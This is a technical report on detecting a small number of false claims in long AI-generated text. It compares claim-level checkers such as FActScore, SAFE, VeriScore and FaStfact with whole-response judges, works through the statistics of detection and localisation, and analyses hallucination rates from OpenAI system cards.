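# Detecting a few false claims in long AI-generated text

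## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text that sometimes contains false statements. Researchers call these statements hallucinations, and the field of hallucination detection builds software to find them. Much of the early work dealt with answers of a sentence or two that each made one claim, so a single label of right or wrong was enough. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that long answers mix true and false material, so a detector has to identify the false parts.

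Suppose a model writes a report about a drug that makes 100 separate factual statements, two of which are false. One gives the wrong maximum dose, and the other cites a clinical trial that never took place. Although 98% of the statements are correct, a doctor who looks up the maximum dose will find the wrong one. The question is which automatic checks would still catch those two false statements if the report were ten or a hundred times as long.

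The example is invented, but the 98% is realistic. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, describe subjects such as the Hendra virus at different lengths. About 98.1% of its statements were accurate at 100 words and 96.9% at 500. Even a few errors can discredit a document. Constantin (2026) reports in *KPMG pulled its AI report* that the consultancy KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents in June 2026 after UBS, Britain's NHS and others said its claims about them were untrue. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, a Deloitte healthcare report for a Canadian province cited several fake studies attributed to real researchers.

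### Claims, and what makes one false

A claim is a short statement, taken from a response, that someone can judge true or false by itself. The idea comes largely from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which split model-written biographies into "atomic facts" of one piece of information each. Sentences were too coarse because a ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 such facts on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. If a response contains n claims and K of them are false, its *FActScore* is (n − K)/n, which is 98/100 for the drug report.

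This formula gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong dose lowers the score by only as much as a wrong middle name. Min and colleagues rejected a stricter rule, under which a text passes only if every claim in it has support, because it gives zero both to a text that is two-thirds right and to one that is a tenth right. That is a sound reason when ranking models, but the strict rule is much closer to what matters when deciding whether to hand the drug report to a doctor.

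The way a text is split into claims also affects its accuracy score, because it determines the denominator, as Belikova and Rykov (2026) note in *Mycelium*, a review of detection benchmarks. If another splitter cut the drug report into 60 larger claims, the same two falsehoods would leave it 96.7% accurate (own arithmetic, as are the later figures worked out for this report). Some errors also appear only when claims are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that blends two men named Dick Hanley, one from American football and the other a swimmer. Wikipedia supports each claim for one of the two men, so the paragraph scores 100%, even though it misleads readers about both.

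Papers often don't distinguish between two meanings of "false". A claim can be wrong about the world, or it can lack support in a particular source, such as a document the model was supposed to summarise. A summary may be false in only one of these senses, because it can add a true fact that its source lacks or repeat a mistake in the source. *HalluLens* (2025) uses "hallucination" only for inconsistency with the user's input or the training data, and "factuality" for agreement with established knowledge, but many other benchmarks use the two words interchangeably.

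*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes two criteria for hallucination. Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer counts as hallucinated if it contains at least one claim that the reference does not support. Under the factual criterion, it counts only if at least one claim contradicts the reference or is specific and untrue. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference is therefore hallucinated under the faithfulness criterion but not under the factual one.

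One test compared GPT-5.4's verdicts on 300 answers, written by the smaller model Mistral-7B, with a human's factual labels. GPT-5.4 judged the same answers under two prompts. With a prompt that described faithfulness, it wrongly rejected 144 of the roughly 147 factually correct answers. With a prompt that described factual correctness, it wrongly rejected 40 of them and accepted 17 incorrect ones. A checker's error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of falsehood the test counted. The definition should depend on the task. A false claim is one that is wrong about the world or, where the task supplies a source text, one that the source does not support.

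### What a checker returns

A claim-level check gives each claim its own score or verdict. It typically splits the response into pieces and compares each piece with evidence or with other answers from the same model. A whole-response judge, usually another language model, reads the full response and gives it a single score or verdict.

Claim scores can also be combined into one number for the whole response, called an aggregated score. The simplest is the mean. Another is the minimum, which is the score of the least trustworthy claim. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) includes both in a comparison of detectors. A whole-response judge also produces one number, but an aggregated score is computed from separate scores for every claim, which leaves room for better ways of combining them than averaging.

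### Detecting, counting and locating

A check can serve three purposes, and success at one does not guarantee success at another.

Detection means deciding whether a response contains any false claim. A release gate, which is software or a person that either releases a text or holds it back, needs this decision. For the drug report, the right output is "hold". *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of answers that models composed using external tools, scores detection in this sense. A response counts as hallucinated if it contains at least one bad passage, and a detector gets credit for flagging the response even if it doesn't locate the passage.

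Ranking models on a benchmark requires only the number of false claims, or equivalently the share K/n, and not which claims are false. Errors on single reports are acceptable as long as they average out over thousands. Bouchard and colleagues tested their aggregated scores against the share of correct claims in each response. The mean did best overall, and the minimum lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. This result is not evidence against using the minimum at a release gate, where the share is irrelevant, and they suggest the minimum for high-risk uses.

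An editor has the most demanding job, because correcting the dose requires finding it. Deciding which claims are false is called localisation. A judge that returns only a verdict on the whole response cannot do this, and a system that returns locations may return poor ones. In *MedHal-Loc*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted one error in each of 300 medical statements, kept 295 for scoring, and checked whether each detector's most suspicious fragment overlapped the error. Their own earlier system, which breaks text into subject–relation–object triples, ranked second of five at detection, but its top fragment hit the error 39.3% of the time, against 36.0% for a fragment picked at random. A much simpler method, which tested each clause against the evidence, hit the error 62.0% of the time, against 41.7% at random. Errors that models make unprompted can be even harder to locate. A human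 expert reviewed 18 passages that language models had marked as the location of a real error and accepted only one, mostly because the real errors reversed a whole conclusion and had no single wrong phrase to mark.

Statisticians encountered the same division long before language models, for instance when looking for a few relevant genes among thousands. *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features* (Klaus and Strimmer, 2011) describes conditions under which a test can establish that some signals are present, and even estimate how common they are, although no threshold can separate them from the noise. Likewise, there might be good grounds for a gate to hold the drug report even though the editor can't tell which lines to fix. Statisticians use higher criticism, a test that looks for more small p-values than chance would produce, for detection, and methods that control the false discovery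 rate, the expected share of wrong selections among all selections, for localisation.

### The statistical terms

Detection is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is the default possibility that the test tries to rule out, here that the report contains no false claims (K = 0). Jin and Ke (2014), in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, call this kind of hypothesis a joint null hypothesis because it covers all the items at once, so a single false claim among the hundred makes it false.

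A claim's p-value is the probability that a true claim would get a suspicion score at least as high. Suppose the checker gives the dose claim a score of 0.93, and 20 of 1,000 claims known to be true scored at least that high. The p-value is then about 0.02, which does not mean the dose has a 2% chance of being correct. The p-values for true claims are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about two of the report's 98 true claims will also have p-values of 0.02 or less by chance. If both false claims do too, four claims will look equally suspicious, and only half of them will be false.

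Sensitivity is the share of false claims that a checker flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that it flags. Obeso and colleagues measured both for a language model with web search that labels names, dates, citations and similar items. They altered facts in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, and the system found 729 of the 904 planted errors, a sensitivity of 80.6%. It also flagged 15.8% of the unaltered items. At those rates, a claim-level check of the drug report would flag, on average, 1.6 of the two false claims and 15.5 of the 98 true ones.

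These rates are workable for a benchmark. A clean report of 100 claims would get 15.8 flags on average and the drug report 17.1. Each false claim adds about 0.65 flags on average, so K can be estimated from the number of flags. For a single report, the estimate would typically be off by five or six claims, which makes it useless. Averaging over a thousand similar reports reduces the typical error to about 0.2 claims, if the rates hold steady and the mistakes are independent.

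The gate has only one report to go on, so the relevant measure is power, the probability that a test raises the alarm when a response contains false claims, at a fixed false-alarm rate for clean responses. That rate applies to whole reports and has to be chosen first, since a gate that held every report would miss nothing. If the gate may hold at most one clean report in twenty and uses only the number of flags, it must set its threshold at about 23 flags, and the drug report reaches that threshold less than one time in ten. So a check can have a sensitivity of 80% for each false claim but a power below 10% for a report that contains two. The individual scores contain more information than the number of flags, and much of the statistical work on rare signals is about using that information.

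All of these figures depend on the checker's threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. AUROC is the probability that a checker ranks a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Obeso and colleagues trained detectors that read a model's internal activations, and the best reached 0.90 on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B. Bouchard and colleagues used only sampled text, and the best claim-level method for each combination of model and dataset scored between 0.67 and 0.80.

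Even with an AUROC of 0.90, an editor who reads claims in order of suspicion reads about ten of the 98 true claims before reaching a typical false one. At 0.67, the editor reads about 32. In a report of 1,000 claims, a checker with the same AUROC of 0.90 puts roughly 100 true claims ahead of a typical false one, so the editor has ten times as much to read.

### Two ways for a text to grow

If the drug report grows from 100 claims to 1,000 and the number of false claims stays at two, its accuracy rises from 98% to 99.8%. If the share of false claims stays fixed instead, there are 20 of them and the report is still 98% accurate. We would expect a fixed number when someone pads a flawed summary with well-checked background, or when an experimenter plants one error in texts of increasing length, and a fixed share when a model keeps making mistakes at a steady rate. The measurements by Zhao and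 colleagues are closer to a fixed share but slightly worse, since the share of wrong statements rose with length. Between 100 and 500 words, it went from 1.9% to 3.1% in the descriptions and from 5.5% to 9.5% in a separate set of biographies.

In the model that Jin and Ke study, the number of signals grows more slowly than the list. It grows roughly as n^(1 − ϑ), where n is the number of items and ϑ is between 0 and 1. At ϑ = ½, a list of 100 items has about 10 signals and a list of 10,000 has about 100, so signals become more numerous but make up a smaller share of the list.

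Whether a check remains useful as reports get longer depends on whether the share or the number of false claims stays fixed. At 1,000 claims with a fixed share, the check that flags 80.6% of false claims and 15.8% of true ones flags about 16 false claims and 155 true ones, the same one-to-ten ratio as at 100 claims. With a fixed number, it flags 1.6 false claims and 158 true ones, a ratio of about one to a hundred. The difference is sharper when the task is to detect whether a report contains any false claims. Under a fixed share, each added page brings more errors, so weak evidence accumulates, and even a crude average of claim scores will eventually separate flawed reports from clean ones, as long as one knows what clean reports score. Under a fixed number, added pages bring only more true claims, some of which look suspicious by chance, so detection depends on whether the two false claims'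 own scores stand out among those of a growing number of true claims.

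## How claim-level and whole-response checkers work

### One paragraph through the pipeline

Suppose the drug in the invented report is Zorvadine, and one paragraph reads: "Zorvadine relaxes the arteries and so lowers blood pressure. The maximum dose is 80 mg a day, or 20 mg for patients with kidney disease. A 2019 trial in Oslo tested this limit. The results are encouraging." The real maximum is 40 mg, and the trial never took place.

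A claim-level checker first uses a language model to extract claims from the text, usually one sentence at a time. Here it should extract five: Zorvadine relaxes the arteries, it lowers blood pressure, its maximum dose is 80 mg, the maximum for kidney patients is 20 mg, and an Oslo trial tested the limit. The model should drop the last sentence because it is an opinion.

The checker then restores any context the claims lost in extraction. "This limit" means nothing by itself, and "the maximum dose is 20 mg" is false without the words about kidney disease. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, an extractor that puts restored words in square brackets. The trial claim would become "A 2019 trial in Oslo tested [the 80 mg daily limit for Zorvadine]". The brackets mark what the extractor inferred, which is less reliable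 than what the text states.

The pipeline next retrieves evidence from a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or from a web search. Many pipelines keep only the snippet shown under each search result. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that snippets averaged 24 words and the full pages about 7,050. In one example, the claim was that the smartphone market grew 27% a year from 2010 to 2015. The snippets gave growth rates for other periods, and the verifier could not decide. A full page contained a table of yearly sales, which the verifier used to correctly reject the claim, but its reason was weak: growth had varied from year to year. A better reason is that the table implies compound growth of about 37% a year.

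To reach a verdict, a language model compares each claim with its evidence. The official prescribing information would refute the 80 mg dose. A search for the Oslo trial would find nothing, so the verdict would probably be "not enough evidence". Wan and colleagues' system, FaStfact, counts that verdict as unsupported, so it can catch invented trials but will also flag true claims that the web barely covers.

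Finally, the checker aggregates the verdicts. Three of the five claims have support, so the paragraph scores 0.6.

### From FActScore to current systems

FActScore set this pattern in 2023. It calls a language model once per sentence to extract claims and once per claim to check them against Wikipedia, which suits biographies but few other topics. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. A model writes several queries for each claim, using the results of earlier queries to write the next. SAFE also uses one call per claim to restore context and another to decide whether the claim is relevant to the question.

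SAFE changed the score as well. Precision P is the share of claims that are supported. Recall R is the smaller of S/K* and 1, where S is the number of supported claims and K* is the number a reader would ideally want. The final score is the harmonic mean of P and R, 2PR/(P + R). This stops a model from scoring well by making very few claims, but it also lets a report with false claims outscore one with none, which makes the score a poor guide for a release gate. With K* at 100, a report of 50 true claims and no false ones scores 0.67, while the drug report, with 98 true claims and two false ones, scores 0.98.

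VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, using neighbouring sentences as context, and drops the separate revision and relevance steps. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports that VeriScore's developers objected that SAFE's relevance check threw out many verifiable claims.

Skipping the relevance check can also inflate scores. FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore all give credit for supported claims that have nothing to do with the question. Amatya and colleagues compared five ways of training models to be more factual. When they filtered out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that answered at length. They also found that the choice of evidence source, judge or recall target changed the scores more than any of the five training methods did.

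FaStfact mainly reduces the number of model calls and searches. It extracts claims from blocks of many sentences, and in the same call the model labels each claim without looking anything up. If the label is definite and the model assigned it a high enough probability, FaStfact skips the search. This is sensible for claims such as "Paris is in France", but a false claim that the model confidently labels as true could pass without a search. Wan and colleagues found that human annotators agreed with 92.9% of the final verdicts, which were supported, unsupported or irrelevant. Agreement fell to 87.5% on biographies. FaStfact gave these an average score of 0.68, worryingly higher than the 0.52 implied by the annotators' labels, though the score also depends on the number of claims.

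Two systems from August 2026 try to split text less. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sentence as the basic unit. It extracts pairs of linked entities from each sentence and builds a graph from them. If the graph is connected and no two entities are more than three links apart, it checks the sentence whole. Otherwise it checks each link, rewrites the undecided ones as fuller claims, and searches again. It rejects the sentence if any link is refuted.

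The second search greatly improves sensitivity. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, without the graph deciding which sentences to split, one round of search caught 16% of unsupported sentences, and adding the second round raised that to 52%. The share of supported sentences wrongly rejected also rose, from about 5% to 11%. Giving the verifier more snippets or full pages in the first round lowered sensitivity, to 11% and 9% respectively. This result fits poorly with the smartphone example, and suggests that a targeted second query helps more than retrieving more text in the first round.

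*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) splits text into small claims but keeps their conditions attached. One example is a sentence that gives France's population in 2026 as 64.5 million, excluding the overseas departments. A splitter that produces only subject–relation–object triples would separate "France has a population of 64.5 million" from the date and the exclusion. TriQua stores the population as a base triple and attaches the date and the exclusion as qualifiers. The verifier checks them together but can mark a single part as wrong. An editor can do more with "the dose is right but the patient group is wrong" than with "unsupported".

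### Scoring claims without outside evidence

Searching is slow, and sometimes there are no sources to search. Other checks have the same model write the report several more times to see which claims recur. The reasoning is that a model tends to repeat facts it has learned, while details it makes up tend to change between versions.

Bouchard and colleagues recommend a simple version, claim-response entailment. It uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. For a claim s and m new responses y₁ to yₘ to the same prompt, the confidence score is

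c(s) = (1/m) × [p(y₁, s) + p(y₂, s) + … + p(yₘ, s)]

where p(y, s) is the estimated probability that response y entails claim s. If five new Zorvadine reports give 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for the 80 mg dose, the claim scores 0.40. In their tests, going beyond five new responses brought almost no improvement.

The method can fail in two ways. If the model learned the wrong dose in training, every new report will repeat it and the claim will look correct. And a true but minor detail may appear in only one version of the report, which makes it look invented. The second problem probably gets worse in long reports, where each new version has more room for different details. One remedy is to divide the probability of entailment by the combined probability of entailment and contradiction, so that versions that don't mention a claim count less against it. But in all ten combinations of model and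 dataset that Bouchard and colleagues tested, the entailment probability alone ranked claims better.

A different approach turns each claim into a question, such as "What is the maximum daily dose of Zorvadine?" for the dose claim. The model answers the question several times, and disagreement among the answers counts against the claim. This works when the question has exactly one right answer, but many small claims are hard to turn into such a question. Bouchard and colleagues use the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor as an example. Comedian and writer are also correct answers to "What was her profession?", so the answers can differ without any being wrong, while "Was she an actor?" contains the answer being checked. A sentence listing all her professions can be turned into a better question, which may be why the method did better on whole sentences than on claims in most cases.

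Both approaches need only the model's text. Probes need access to the model itself. As a model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes a long list of numbers, its internal activations. Obeso and colleagues train a small classifier on these numbers to estimate whether each token belongs to an invented name, date, citation or similar item. For token i, with activations hᵢ, the estimate is

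pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

where w and b are learned weights and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The score of an entity is the highest score among its tokens, because the error may sit in only one of them. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the last digits are wrong.

The probe runs while the model writes, so it could flag the Oslo trial before the sentence ends. Its training labels came from the web-search labeller described earlier. A human checked 50 of those labels and agreed with 84%. The labeller also counted an entity as invented when it found too little information to decide, so the probe may learn to flag obscure names as well as false ones. A probe that looks for entities is poorly suited to catching a reversed conclusion, such as "raises" for "lowers", although Obeso and colleagues noticed that their probes sometimes flagged broader false statements.

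### Judging the whole response at once

A whole-response judge skips extraction. The simplest version is one prompt containing the full report, a source document if there is one, and a request for a verdict. The judge processes the dose together with the kidney-disease condition, and it can detect that page 2 contradicts page 9, which a check on isolated claims would miss. But it has to find one wrong number among a hundred statements, and a verdict of "accurate" doesn't show that it checked that number.

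Checking short texts without splitting them works well. Liu and colleagues tested claims that came with their evidence, and judging each claim whole beat all three splitting methods overall. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 86.2 against 85.9 for the splitting method TriQua with the larger of two Qwen models, and 87.6 against 83.5 with the smaller. The splitting methods lost mainly by rejecting true claims, because a claim split into four parts can fail on any one of them. This is weak evidence about long reports, where a single verdict has to cover a hundred claims.

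An NLI model can also judge a whole response by estimating the probability that the source document entails it. A document entails a response only if it entails every claim in it, so one unsupported claim should bring the probability of entailment close to zero. This is a difficult task for a small classifier. Metropolitansky and Larson tried an NLI model on the much easier task of deciding whether single claims followed from the text they came from. Its answers differed from their labels on 32 of 80 claims in one set-up and 12 in another, while a prompted language model's answers differed on five.

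Google DeepMind's benchmark FACTS Grounding uses an all-or-nothing rule. Models answer questions about a long document, and other language models judge the answers. An answer passes only if the document supports everything in it that needs support. Min and colleagues rejected this rule for ranking models. The judge still has to find the drug report's two errors for the rule to help.

### Combining claim scores

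Claim-level checks need another rule to reach a verdict on the whole report. Let cᵢ be the confidence, from 0 to 1, that claim i is true, and let τ be the threshold below which the checker flags a claim. Suppose the five Zorvadine claims score 0.95, 0.97, 0.40, 0.85 and 0.15, and τ is 0.5.

| Rule | Formula | Zorvadine paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (c₁ + … + cₙ)/n | 0.66 |
| Minimum | smallest cᵢ | 0.15 |
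| Geometric mean | (c₁ × … × cₙ)^(1/n) | 0.54 |
| Any-flag | alarm if at least one cᵢ < τ | alarm |
| Count | number of claims with cᵢ < τ | 2 |

Low scores lower the geometric mean more than the ordinary mean, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. The any-flag rule, which flags a response if any of its claims is flagged, is equivalent to putting a threshold on the lowest claim score. It is also a count rule that flags the response at one flagged claim, whereas a more tolerant rule might require five.

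If the checker gives each claim a verdict of 1 for supported or 0 for unsupported instead of a score, the mean is the FActScore, and taking the minimum applies the all-or-nothing rule of FACTS Grounding. The two benchmarks could therefore give the drug report 0.98 and 0, respectively, from the same verdicts. The rules also react differently to length, if only because one unsupported claim among n can lower the mean by at most 1/n.

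### What extraction loses

None of these rules can find a false claim that the extractor left out. Metropolitansky and Larson measured how often extractors omit verifiable information, using 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. A language model broke each sentence into pieces of information, labelled each piece as verifiable or not, and checked whether the extracted claims covered it. VeriScore's claims covered 56.1% of the verifiable pieces, SAFE's 87.4% and Claimify's 87.6%. DnD, which splits sentences and restores context in one prompt, covered the most, at 92.2%, but 11% of its claims did not follow from the original text, compared with about 1% for Claimify and VeriScore. Such claims can be false even when the response is right, which causes false alarms.

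If extractors miss true and false claims equally often, an extractor with VeriScore's coverage would miss both of the drug report's false claims in about 19% of cases, so neither would be checked. With SAFE's coverage, this would happen in fewer than 2% of cases.

Other measurements are milder:

- Bouchard and colleagues checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found only three missing. Their texts were biographies and lists of facts about topics such as mountains and chemical elements.
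- Wan and colleagues asked a language model to look for claims that VeriScore had missed. It found 9.5% to 18.7% as many as VeriScore had extracted, depending on which model wrote the text.
- Human annotators added 2.2 claims per response to FaStfact's output, about 12% of the corrected list. The share was highest, at 16%, for the set with the longest answers, though that set also contained different kinds of task.

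Some of the disagreement comes from counting different units. If an extractor keeps a sentence's main point but drops the date, Metropolitansky and Larson count that as an omission, while someone looking for whole missing claims may not. Their stricter count seems more relevant here, because an extractor can drop a wrong dose or date without losing the main point.

Extractors also omit some content by design. For each of the four models that Wan and colleagues sampled, VeriScore had wrongly filtered out as irrelevant more than half of the claims missing from its output. Claimify drops a sentence if it cannot determine a single reading, even when part of the sentence is clear. This affected between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences, depending on the underlying model. Dropping them is reasonable for a benchmark, but a release gate should send them to a person for review.

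Lost context is harder to notice, because the claim still gets a verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson took extracted claims, added as much context as the source allowed, and checked both versions against search results. The verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the extractor and search engine. For 6.5% to 8.2% of claims, the search results supported the original version but not the one with added context, so a checker could miss an error. The reverse happened for 4.4% to 5.9%, which would mean four to six false alarms among the drug report's 98 true claims. Some of these changes are probably search noise, since a longer claim leads to different results. The four extractors work quite differently, but their results were within two points of each other.

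How much context goes missing also depends on the subject. When Liu and colleagues had a language model judge whether claims made sense on their own, plain triples passed 98% of the time for biographies but 91% for a broader set of topics. The rates were 98% and 95% for TriQua's claims and 99% and 98% for VeriScore's, though VeriScore sometimes added context that the source did not contain.

Extraction can also produce claims that nobody can check or that repeat each other. Wan and colleagues found fault with 39 of the 57 claims that SAFE extracted from a single 19-sentence answer. Some were vague ("The implications are significant"), some were empty, and many repeated each other. One answer can't establish a general rate, but repetition is likely in long reports because they tend to state their main points in a summary and again in the body. If the incorrect 80 mg dose appears in both places,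 one mistake becomes two false claims whose scores rise and fall together. Formulas that treat claims as independent would count these as two separate pieces of evidence.

The number of claims, n, depends on the extractor. On the same set of answers, Wang and colleagues report an average of 94 claims per answer from SAFE, 34 from VeriScore and 17 from FaStfact. A threshold such as "hold the report at five flags" is therefore meaningful only for a specific extractor.

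### What each check costs as a report grows

Wan and colleagues give formulas for the number of model calls in each search-based pipeline, and Bouchard and colleagues do the same for checks based on resampling. The table shows the results for reports of 100 and 1,000 claims, with four claims per sentence. The counts are based on five searches per claim for SAFE and one for the other search-based pipelines. FaStfact reads 25 sentences at a time and searches for 30% of claims, and the resampling methods use five samples.

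| Check | Model calls, 100 claims | Model calls, 1,000 claims | Searches, 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 125 | 1,250 | 0 |
| SAFE | 825 | 8,250 | 5,000 |
| VeriScore | 125 | 1,250 | 1,000 |
| FaStfact | 31 | 310 | 300 |
| Claim-response entailment | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Questions from claims | 701 | 7,001 | 0 |
| Whole-response judge | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a fixed block size and a fixed share of searches, FaStfact's cost grows in proportion to the length of the text, although Wan and colleagues describe it as growing more slowly. It starts from a lower base, but as with every pipeline that checks claims one by one, checking ten times as many claims costs ten times as much.

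The figure of six calls for claim-response entailment is somewhat misleading, because five of them each generate a complete new report, and an NLI model then makes five comparisons per claim, or 5,000 for 1,000 claims. Each comparison includes a full report, so a report ten times as long gives the NLI model about a hundred times as much text to process. Splitting the new reports into claims and comparing claims with claims doesn't avoid this, because the number of comparisons then grows with the square of the number of claims. Bouchard and colleagues left that version out of their claim-level tests because of the computation it required, even though their responses averaged only about 25 claims.

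Measured token use differs from one test to another. In Wan and colleagues' own comparison, FaStfact used about 5,600 tokens per response, VeriScore 22,800 and SAFE 49,600. Wang and colleagues ran the same three with GPT-4o-mini and got about 22,800, 30,800 and 58,900, with ElementCheck at 25,400. The three ranked in the same order in both tests, but FaStfact used about 75% fewer tokens than VeriScore in the first and about 25% fewer in the second.

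The whole-response judge and the probe use the least compute. The judge reads the report once, and the probe adds almost no compute to writing it. However, a probe needs access to the model's activations, which companies that sell closed models don't usually provide. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on one model also detected invented entities in text from others, which partly solves this problem. Someone could run a closed model's report through an open model and read the open model's activations, which would take one extra pass over the text.

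## How many false claims long outputs contain

The number of false claims in a long report depends on how often the model makes mistakes, and developers publish some figures on this in system cards, which describe their tests of a new model. OpenAI's cards are useful here because several report, for the same responses, both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses that contain an error. A release gate requires the second rate, which can't be calculated from the first without knowing how errors are spread across responses.

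### Wrong claims and flawed responses

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two error rates for the company's models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A second language model with web access extracted the claims from each answer and looked for major and minor errors. The claim rate is the share of claims with either kind of error, while the response rate is the share of responses with at least one major error.

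The first three columns of figures below come from an OpenAI chart, and the last is this report's own arithmetic. Gpt-5-thinking is the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering, and o3 was its predecessor. The faster gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o.

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Responses with any error, if errors were independent |
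|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |

The last column uses a standard formula. If each of n claims is false with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are true is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one error is therefore

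1 − (1 − p)^n

For gpt-5-thinking, 7.2 correct claims at 95.5% accuracy means about 7.5 claims in total. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false claim would be 1 − 0.955^7.5, or about 29%. The measured figure is 4.8%, about a sixth of that.

The 29% is for errors of any kind and the 4.8% is only for major ones, so the two numbers don't conflict. If errors were independent and one wrong claim in seven were major, the formula would give 4.8%. For the other three models, roughly one wrong claim in five would have to be major.

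Errors are also likely to cluster in a few responses. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, the employer and the dates wrong in one answer and make no mistakes in the next nine. Suppose 10% of responses are about subjects the model has little information about, with 45% of their claims wrong, and the rest contain no errors. The overall share of false claims is still 4.5%, but only about 10% of responses contain an error. Whenever the error rate varies between responses, the share of responses with an error is lower than the formula gives. Variation in length has a similar effect, since an answer with no factual claims can't contain a false one.

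Clustering alone probably doesn't explain the gap. With 4.5% of its claims wrong, gpt-5-thinking makes about 0.34 wrong claims per response. If all of them were major and fell within 4.8% of responses, those responses would contain an average of about seven wrong claims each, which is nearly every claim in a response of average length. Severity therefore probably explains a good part of the gap, though the chart doesn't show exactly how much.

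How errors are divided among reports matters much more when the reports are long. At 100 claims and a 4.5% error rate, the formula predicts that 99% of reports contain an error. In the clustered example, the figure stays at 10% however long the reports get, and each flawed 100-claim report has about 45 false claims, which should be easy to detect. So the same claim rate could mean that nearly every long report has a few errors, or that most have none and a minority have many. Reports with only one or two errors, like the drug report, are hard for a checker, and you can't tell from the claim rate how common they are.

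The grader also makes mistakes. OpenAI had people assess claims that the grader had extracted, and they agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. When the company inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. That is somewhat reassuring, but if the grader wrongly flagged even 2% of true claims, false alarms would make up more than two-fifths of the 4.5% of claims it marked as errors.

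OpenAI also tested the models on prompts from FActScore and LongFact, a set of questions that ask for detailed answers about people, places and broader concepts. It published only claim rates for these prompts, as is standard for those benchmarks. A response rate would have been most informative here because the answers are longer.

### How the later cards changed the measure

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) covers GPT-5.2. It still uses prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and counts responses with at least one major error. OpenAI judged GPT-5.2 Thinking to be on par with its predecessors or slightly better. With browsing enabled, its hallucination rate was below 1% in each of five domains, including legal and financial questions.

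The AI news site Aigazine gives overall error rates for GPT-5.2 Thinking of 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses. For the older gpt-5-thinking, it gives 1.1% and 7.3%. OpenAI reported 4.5% and 4.8% for that older model in August, so its claim rate fell to about a quarter of the earlier figure while its response rate rose by about half. OpenAI warns that values for older models come from their latest versions and may vary slightly, but these changes are much larger. The prompts, the grader or the way of extracting claims probably changed.

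The average number of wrong claims per response can't be smaller than the share of responses that contain one. If 0.8% of claims are wrong and 5.8% of responses contain a major wrong claim, the average response must contain at least 7.25 claims. If it contained only 7.5, as in August, almost every wrong claim would have to be major and the only one in its response. If one wrong claim in five were major and errors were independent, the average response would need about 37 claims. So the December grader may have split answers into many more claims. SAFE and FaStfact differed by even more than that in the number of claims they found in the same answers.

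In 2026 OpenAI began to report results on harder prompts, drawn from conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors, and to count any error in a response instead of only major ones. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's on such prompts, but its responses were only 18% less likely to contain an error.

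The gap was wider for the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a 23% improvement over GPT-5.4 for individual claims, but only a 3% reduction in how often responses contain an error. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5's tendency to make more claims per response. The card describes claims as 23% "more likely to be factually correct", which is possible only if at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct. OpenAI probably means that the share of false claims fell by 23%.

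The formula supports that explanation. Even if responses stay the same length, the share of responses with an error can fall less than the share of claims that are false, because when most responses contain several errors, removing a third of the errors leaves most responses flawed. This could account for the whole GPT-5.4 gap if about 78% of GPT-5.2's responses contained an error, which is conceivable on prompts chosen for past failures. For GPT-5.5, the same explanation would require errors in about 98% of GPT-5.4's responses. A simpler possibility is that GPT-5.5's responses contained more claims than GPT-5.4's, by as much as a quarter. Its answers to the clinicians' questions in HealthBench Professional were about 15% longer than GPT-5.4's, although the two models wrote about the same amount on the general HealthBench questions.

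OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) added two more sets of prompts, one of fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations and one of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI says that it chose all three sets to be hard and that the results don't reflect how often errors occur in ordinary use.

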